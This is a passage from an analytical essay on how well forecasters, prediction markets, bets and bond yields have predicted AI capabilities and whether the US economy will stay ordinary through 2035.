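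The superforecaster who gave slow progress a 3 percent chance accepts part of the survey's conclusion. He thinks he differs from the others about 2030 mainly because he expects AI to spread faster. His median estimate is that AI's effects on the whole economy will start to become obvious in early 2030. But he doubts that forecasts ten or more years ahead can separate AI's abilities from its adoption. Economists usually estimate how quickly existing companies will adopt a technology, whereas sufficiently capable AI could help create new companies run mostly by AI. On this view, an economist who expects highly capable AI in 2030 but an ordinary economy in 2035 has to explain what would keep such companies from growing.

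## How far those probabilities can be trusted

Many of these forecasters have made predictions about AI before, and most of the ones that can now be checked underestimated what AI would be able to do. Predictions that machines would soon replace workers have more often overestimated how quickly that would happen.

### Forecasts of what AI could do

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts made predictions about threats to humanity. Of its 172 questions, 38 have since resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had put on what then happened in AI:

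| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score on MMLU, the academic exam | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score on QuALITY, a reading test with long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The same general improvement in language models lay behind all four mistakes, so they were not separate. The participants do not underestimate every new technology, though. They overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air in 2024. The superforecasters' median was 0.32 million tonnes, and the result was 0.01 million.

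Later forecasts of AI were off by more, over shorter periods. In November and December 2025 the institute's LEAP panel predicted scores on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected the best model to solve 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 33 percent soon after the survey closed, about five years early, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. One reader objected that the set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five, and that earlier models had together already solved three. That makes the jump less impressive, but the forecast was still far too low.

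Todd, who sits on the panel, has scored his own predictions too. In August 2025 he expected AI to solve 32 percent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 and 97 percent in 2030. He was more optimistic than most of the panel. AI solved 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026.

The largest forecasting error may be in research mathematics. In December 2024, over 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium problem. OpenAI claims that its AI solved one in September 2026. Mathematicians may need several years to validate the proof, so the forecast could still turn out to be less wrong than it now appears.

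Todd blames part of his error on underestimating exponential growth. Suppose a model scores 2 percent on a hard test and doubles its score every six months. After two years it scores 32 percent, but someone who expected it to gain two points every six months would have predicted 10 percent. Todd also hedged between the slower trend from before 2024 and the faster one that followed, and the faster one continued.

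Some one-year forecasts have been fairly accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores a survey in which 421 people, mostly recruited through a newsletter and social media, made predictions for the year ahead. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7 percent. They were too low on a cybersecurity test (62 percent against an actual 82) and too high on a coding test (88 against 80.9). Half of them expected machines to beat people at every task by 2030, but those who gave later dates predicted the benchmarks about equally well. So accuracy about next year's test scores is not much of a guide to who is right about the next decade.

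Todd finds that only the leaders of AI companies were usually too optimistic, and that what they promised within six months tended to take six to 18 months. This finding suits his own argument, made in March 2025, that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, though he openly lists the predictions he got wrong.

The forecasting record is a good reason to think the surveys put the odds of slow progress by 2030 too high, but a weaker reason to dismiss a stall in the early 2030s. Someone who extends the trend will beat more cautious forecasters every year until the trend breaks, and scores from before the break don't help predict it.

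### Automation that came late

In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because within five years AI would read scans better than they did. Nine years later American hospitals were offering a record number of training posts in radiology. Software became good at finding particular problems on particular scans, but radiologists also advise other doctors and take responsibility for the diagnosis, and the number of scans kept rising.

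Forecasts of self-driving cars missed by more. John Zimmer, a founder of the taxi company Lyft, predicted in 2016 that driverless cars would provide most of its rides within five years. In 2019 Elon Musk expected more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020. In October 2026, six years after Musk's date, Waymo had about 4,000 cars, or 0.4 percent of his figure. Waymo's safety record suggests that the technology could work, as both men expected, but later than they predicted.

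The most famous estimate is harder to judge. In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, both at Oxford, put 47 percent of American jobs at high risk of being automated by computers. They and a group of machine learning researchers labelled 70 occupations as automatable or not. They then trained a statistical model to predict those labels from nine measures of how much each job depends on skills such as dexterity, originality and persuasion, and applied it to 702 occupations. A job counted as high risk if the model put its probability of automation above 70 percent.

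Frey and Osborne were estimating in 2013 what machines could technically do within "perhaps a decade or two", a period that could run to 2033. Many readers took their 47 percent figure as a forecast of layoffs. Nothing like a 47 percent loss has happened so far, and the number of jobs in the United States rose from about 150 million in 2014 to 170 million in 2025.

"The Future of Employment" (2013) has proved less accurate in its ranking of occupations than in its estimate of the total share of jobs at risk. It gave accountants and auditors a 94 percent probability of automation and application software developers about 4 percent. America has more accountants now than in 2013, and programming is the work that AI has changed most. A 2026 ranking of exposed occupations could be just as wrong about what AI will do in 2035.

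The deadlines for newer predictions of this kind have not yet passed. In February 2026 Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, said that within 12 to 18 months AI would fully automate most tasks people do at a computer, according to Precariat Musings' *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off*. The 18 months end in August 2027. He will probably be wrong, because when Epoch AI tried the best models on its own staff's work in 2026, their output on every task still needed revision.

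### Whether one record carries over to the other

If forecasters underestimated AI's abilities, they may also be too confident that the economy of 2035 will be ordinary. To estimate roughly how much too confident, suppose the forecasters' record justifies odds of 10, 50 and 40 percent for slow, moderate and rapid progress, instead of the economists' 39, 47 and 14. The table applies both sets of odds to the previous section's three invented assumptions about how likely the economy is to stay ordinary in each scenario.

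| Chance of an ordinary economy if progress is slow, moderate or rapid | With the economists' odds | With the corrected odds |
|---|---|---|
| 98%, 90%, 60% | 89% | 79% |
| 95%, 75%, 30% | 76% | 59% |
| 90%, 60%, 10% | 65% | 43% |

The correction subtracts 10 points if AI's effects on the economy are mild and 22 if they are strong. Whether the same people can judge those effects therefore matters most, and their record of doing so is short. Todd and most other panellists correctly expected no large change in output or employment by late 2026, but the question was easy, because anyone who predicted no change at all would also have been right.

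In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) argues that skill at forecasting AI's abilities does not carry over to forecasting politics or culture. People who forecast AI's abilities well largely extended straight lines on logarithmic graphs, and no such graph exists for politics or culture. Nardo's main example is an essay that Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project wrote in 2021 about the world of 2026. Kokotajlo correctly foresaw chatbots that reason in written notes, then agents, and roughly how large the training runs would be. He also expected a surge of AI propaganda and an internet split into separate ideological networks, and neither happened as he described. *AI 2027*, which he co-wrote, was roughly on track about technology but wrongly predicted that China would merge its AI laboratories by mid-2026.

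Nardo's failures are political and cultural, and most come from one forecaster, so they do not directly test anyone's view of jobs or growth. The closest economic test is the revenue of AI companies, which even the optimists underestimated. Respondents to Epoch AI's survey expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have $16 billion of annualised revenue at the end of 2025, and the companies had $30.4 billion. *AI 2027* predicted that the largest AI company would have annualised revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic had about $65 billion. But the survey respondents overestimated how many Americans would call technology the country's most important problem. They expected 2 percent, and the actual figure was 0.6 percent.

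AI companies' revenue can also exceed every forecast without noticeably affecting GDP. The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic passed $100 billion a year by July 2026, which is about 0.3 percent of US output.

The economist Bryan Caplan treats AI's abilities and economic growth as separate subjects. In Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet*, he concedes that he will probably lose a bet to Matthew Barnett on AI's abilities, and he offers Barnett another, against explosive growth of the world economy by 2043. AI passed Caplan's exams sooner than he expected, but that doesn't make the second bet foolish, because building permits and unions can slow economic growth even when AI is capable.

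In the 2022 tournament, every correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their views about long-term dangers was close to zero. So the record justifies raising the odds of rapid progress, but gives little reason to discard economists' forecasts of what would follow. Those forecasts are still untested where they matter most, because no economy has yet absorbed AI as capable as in the rapid scenario.

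### Why a forecast for 2035 is hard to check

Forecasters improve by finding out when they were wrong, but the tournament's 38 resolved questions all covered three years or less, and its next large group resolves in 2030. The official employment projections have the longest record of ten-year forecasts, and they have missed by several percentage points in both directions.

In the tournament, individual forecasters also failed to beat two very simple rules, one that nothing would change and one that the current trend would continue. The median of many people's answers was much more accurate, but it did not clearly beat the trend rule. Both rules predict an ordinary economy in 2035. They did well partly because many questions asked about rare events that did not happen, but they always miss turning points.

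Even knowing the outcome in 2035 will do little to show which forecasters were right. Suppose one forecaster gives an ordinary economy a 90 percent chance, another gives it 75 percent, and a reader trusts them equally. If the economy turns out to be ordinary, the reader should favour the first by only 55 to 45. If it doesn't, the reader should favour the second by 71 to 29. Telling them apart reliably would take a long series of similar questions, and this is only one.

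Conditional forecasts are also hard to check. Karger and colleagues asked economists to forecast growth under slow, moderate and rapid progress, and at most one of those forecasts can be compared with actual growth. By the economists' own odds, there is an 86 percent chance that rapid progress won't happen and nobody will be able to score their forecasts for it.

A conditional forecast can also mislead someone who reads it as cause and effect. Metaculus asked how employment would change if AI benchmarks stagnated. Benchmarks might stagnate because of a war over Taiwan or a financial crash, and either would destroy jobs by itself. A forecaster who takes this into account will predict more job losses under stagnation than stagnation alone would cause. A stall alone could therefore reduce employment by less than the 0.8 percent in the median forecast.

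Some forecasting questions are settled by someone's opinion. The 2022 tournament asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance while experts gave it 9 percent. LEAP's scenarios depend on a vote among panellists, who may remember their own predictions. Official statistics, such as the GDP and unemployment figures in the working test, are a more reliable way to settle a question.

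The probabilities also depend heavily on definitions. In 2022 superforecasters gave even odds that "advanced AI" would exist by 2060, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*. A follow-up survey defined AGI as cheap systems that could fully replace human labour, or an equally profound transformation, and they gave it only a 13 percent chance by 2070. In spring 2026 the forecasts of LEAP's superforecasters implied about a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2047. LEAP's definition left out physical work, which explains part of the rise. Forecasters probably also changed their minds, and estimates that changed this much in four years could change again before 2030.

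### What AI forecasting systems add

An AI forecasting system is usually an ordinary language model with added software that makes it research a question at length before giving a probability. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a test in which a system made by the company FutureSearch was asked whether the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. After five minutes and at a cost of $8, it gave a probability of 7 percent, with 212 sources. A rival system gave 8.8 percent, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10 percent.

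In a spring 2026 contest on Metaculus, people took the first two places and an AI system came third. By November, the best systems equalled or beat top human forecasters on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026). Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, is more cautious. Its *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* explains that ForecastBench, the best-known comparison, has questions running from a week to ten years. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* points out that the questions resolved so far are mostly short-range and rich in data, which favours machines. Nobody has yet scored an AI system on a nine-year forecast of the economy.

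AI systems are known to be weak on conditional questions. The Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year before Alexander wrote, and they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts told Alexander that the systems had probably improved since then but were still worse than the best human forecasters.

To find the effect of a stall on employment, a forecaster should hold everything else fixed, including wars, recessions and immigration. Ten such factors that can each go two ways make 1,024 combinations. That is too many for a human panel, but in principle a machine could make a forecast for each one for the price of the computing. The institute is testing whether this works in Freeciv, a strategy game. Researchers can load a saved game, change one thing and play on from there many times to learn the true effect, then compare it with the forecast.

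One system could also answer a whole set of questions from the same assumptions. That would avoid results like the Metaculus medians for 2035, in which output per hour rises 29 percent and the typical wage rises 3 percent.

AI systems misjudge AI progress in the same way people do. In the summer of 2026, Alexander reports, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year. FutureSearch put the chance of a slowdown treaty between the United States and China, enforced by monitoring data centres, at 1 percent, and its rival put it at 2.2 percent. Alexander doubts that the systems are any good at questions this unusual. He wants such a treaty and so has a reason to hope they are wrong, but their record on AI gives his doubt some support.

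Forecasting is also a small test of whether AI will level off. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, because such events depend too much on chance. Alexander expects the answer to be clear within about two years.

### Wagers on a normal economy

A bet makes both sides put their disagreement into numbers. In February 2026 the writer Freddie deBoer offered to bet Alexander $5,000 that the US economy would still be normal on 14 February 2029. He listed 17 conditions and would lose if any failed. Alexander thought three years was too short and offered to make the same bet for 2036, which would have covered the whole period to 2035.

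Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* put the chance that all 17 would hold at 61 percent in late February. Manifold is a site where people trade predictions for play money. A second page, Manifold's *Will the US economy still be "normal*, prices each condition separately. These are some of the prices from April:

| Condition for February 2029 | Chance that it holds |
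|---|---|
| Income inequality, as measured by the Gini coefficient, is below 0.60 | 92% |
| Unemployment is at most 18% | 89% |
| GDP is no more than 30% below or 35% above its level of February 2026 | 86% |
| Output per hour has grown by at most 8% in any year and 20% in three | 78% |
| No official occupational category has lost half its jobs | 71% |

These limits are much looser than the working test. GDP could grow by 5 percent a year, or unemployment could reach 17 percent, and deBoer could still win. In what appears to be his own comment under Kling's *AI and the Economy*, he explains that the pandemic pushed unemployment close to 15 percent in 2020, and he did not want to lose because of a disaster unrelated to AI.

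The condition about occupations is much stricter than it looks. The Bureau of Labor Statistics divides work into about 800 occupations, some of them tiny. If each had a one in a thousand chance of shrinking by half within three years, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.999^800, or 55 percent. Traders didn't know whether deBoer meant these occupations or the 22 major groups.

The 8 percent chance that America's Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, jumps above 0.60 in three years is not believable. The coefficient is a little under 0.5 and has moved by only a few hundredths in 30 years. This gives reason to doubt the other probabilities too, since traders have little reason to tie up play money for years to correct such errors. The 11 percent chance of unemployment above 18 percent is probably also far too high.

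Kling, an economist, gave deBoer about a 60 percent chance of winning. But he expected many or all of the 17 limits to be broken within six to eight years, which would be 2032 to 2034.

Real-money prediction markets cover shorter periods, and none of the forecasts here extends to 2035. *AI Employment Futures* (2026) collected prices in February 2026 from the exchange Kalshi, which implied a 37 percent chance that unemployment would exceed 5 percent during 2026 and a 4 percent chance that it would exceed 10 percent. Metaculus forecasters, who do not stake money, expected unemployment to average 6.2 percent in 2027. It was 4 percent in November 2026, so it would have to rise quickly for them to be right.

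Some private bets also look too pessimistic about jobs and the AI industry. In *I bet superforecaster David Manheim 2 k$*, Grilo wagered $2,000 against Manheim's $1,000 that US unemployment would be below 8 percent in 2027. At those odds, Manheim's side is worth taking only for someone who thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance of unemployment at 8 percent or more. In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt agreed to pay Marcus (not the AI critic Gary Marcus) $5,000 if the market had not crashed by the end of 2026, and to receive $25,000 if it had. A crash required at least one of OpenAI and Anthropic to earn far less than either does now, so Remmelt has almost certainly lost.

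The largest wager is Moll's bet against explosive growth. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 that US output per person would rise by at least 15 percent within a year at some point before the end of 2033. Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 that it would not. The rise is measured from the previous peak, so a rebound from a recession does not count.

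At odds of four to one, each side breaks even if the chance of such growth is 20 percent. Moll's side thinks the chance is lower and MacAskill's thinks it is higher, so 20 percent is not a shared estimate. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sides with Moll.

The break-even chance may be above 20 percent, because money would matter less in a country that was suddenly much richer. If a dollar were worth half as much to the bettors in the fast world, the break-even chance would be 33 percent. MacAskill partly avoids this problem because his winnings would go to charities that work on AI safety and similar risks, which he may think would need the money most in that world.

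Moll could win the bet even if 2035 were far from ordinary, for example after five years of growth at 8 percent.

### What interest rates can reveal

Bond investors stake far more money than anyone on a betting site, and over much longer periods. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023) that bond prices contain a forecast of AI. They look at real interest rates (rates after inflation).

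They argue that people who expect to be much richer in 20 years have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow against their future income. People who expect AI to kill everyone also have less reason to save, because they don't expect to be around to spend the money. Either way, fewer people want to lend, so borrowers have to offer higher interest rates. *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025) adds that these expectations should affect even government bonds, which have no direct link to AI, because they change how much the whole economy saves.

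A standard formula in economics puts the two effects together:

r = ρ + δ + γ × g

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, δ is the yearly chance of a catastrophe that makes savings worthless, and g is the growth of consumption per person. γ measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. If ρ is 1 percent, γ is 1, δ is zero and growth is 2 percent, the rate is 3 percent. Growth of 10 percent would raise it to 11 percent, and a yearly catastrophe risk of 3 percent would add 3 percentage points.

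When Chow and colleagues first made the argument, real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that either AI was unlikely to transform the economy within that time, or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would.

Each step is open to objection. Growth might not make the typical saver feel richer. A worker who expects AI to take her job and enrich its owners has good reason to save more, which would push rates down. *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, objects that growth can take different forms. If growth brought new goods that people badly wanted, such as a treatment that added 20 years of life, they might save to afford it.

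The link between expecting a catastrophe and interest rates is even weaker. Few people who fear the end of the world run up debts, perhaps because they plan for the possibility that they will survive and have to repay them.

Competition for wealth could also push interest rates up. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models a world in which each household's share of automated labour depends on its wealth when that labour arrives. Households therefore compete for wealth in advance, and rates rise substantially before the technology exists. If the model is right, low rates are stronger evidence that investors do not expect such AI soon.

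The last step assumes that investors as a group would notice fast growth coming. A few hundred people who expect it cannot move a market worth trillions of dollars. They can bet against long-term bonds, but they profit only when other investors come to agree with them, which might take ten years.

The formula also works less well when investors are unsure. Suppose they expect growth of 2 percent for eight years and see some chance that it will then be 10 percent for the next 22. With ρ and γ as before and no risk of catastrophe, the rate on a 30-year loan would be:

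| Chance of fast growth after eight years | 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| None | 3.0% |
| 20% | 3.6% |
| 50% | 4.8% |
| Certain | 8.9% |

A 20 percent chance of explosive growth hardly changes interest rates, because savers care most about having money if they stay relatively poor. Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors don't think explosive growth is nearly certain, but they do little to show that investors rule it out.

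Actual rates have risen. The yield on inflation-protected 30-year US government bonds went from slightly below zero at the end of 2021 to about 2.5 percent in 2025, a larger change than a 20 percent chance of fast growth would cause. But over the same years the Federal Reserve raised rates to fight inflation and the government borrowed heavily. Borrowing to build data centres could also raise rates, even if every lender expected AI to disappoint. A fair test for late 2026 needs newer yields, because those from 2025 predate the much stronger AI of 2026.

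We still could not tell from newer bond yields whether 2035 will be ordinary. Suppose investors became certain that growth would be 5 percent a year from 2030 to 2035, enough to fail the working test, and 2 percent in every other year. Average growth over 30 years would rise by only half a percentage point, and so would the rate. Bond yields often move that much in a few months for reasons unrelated to AI.
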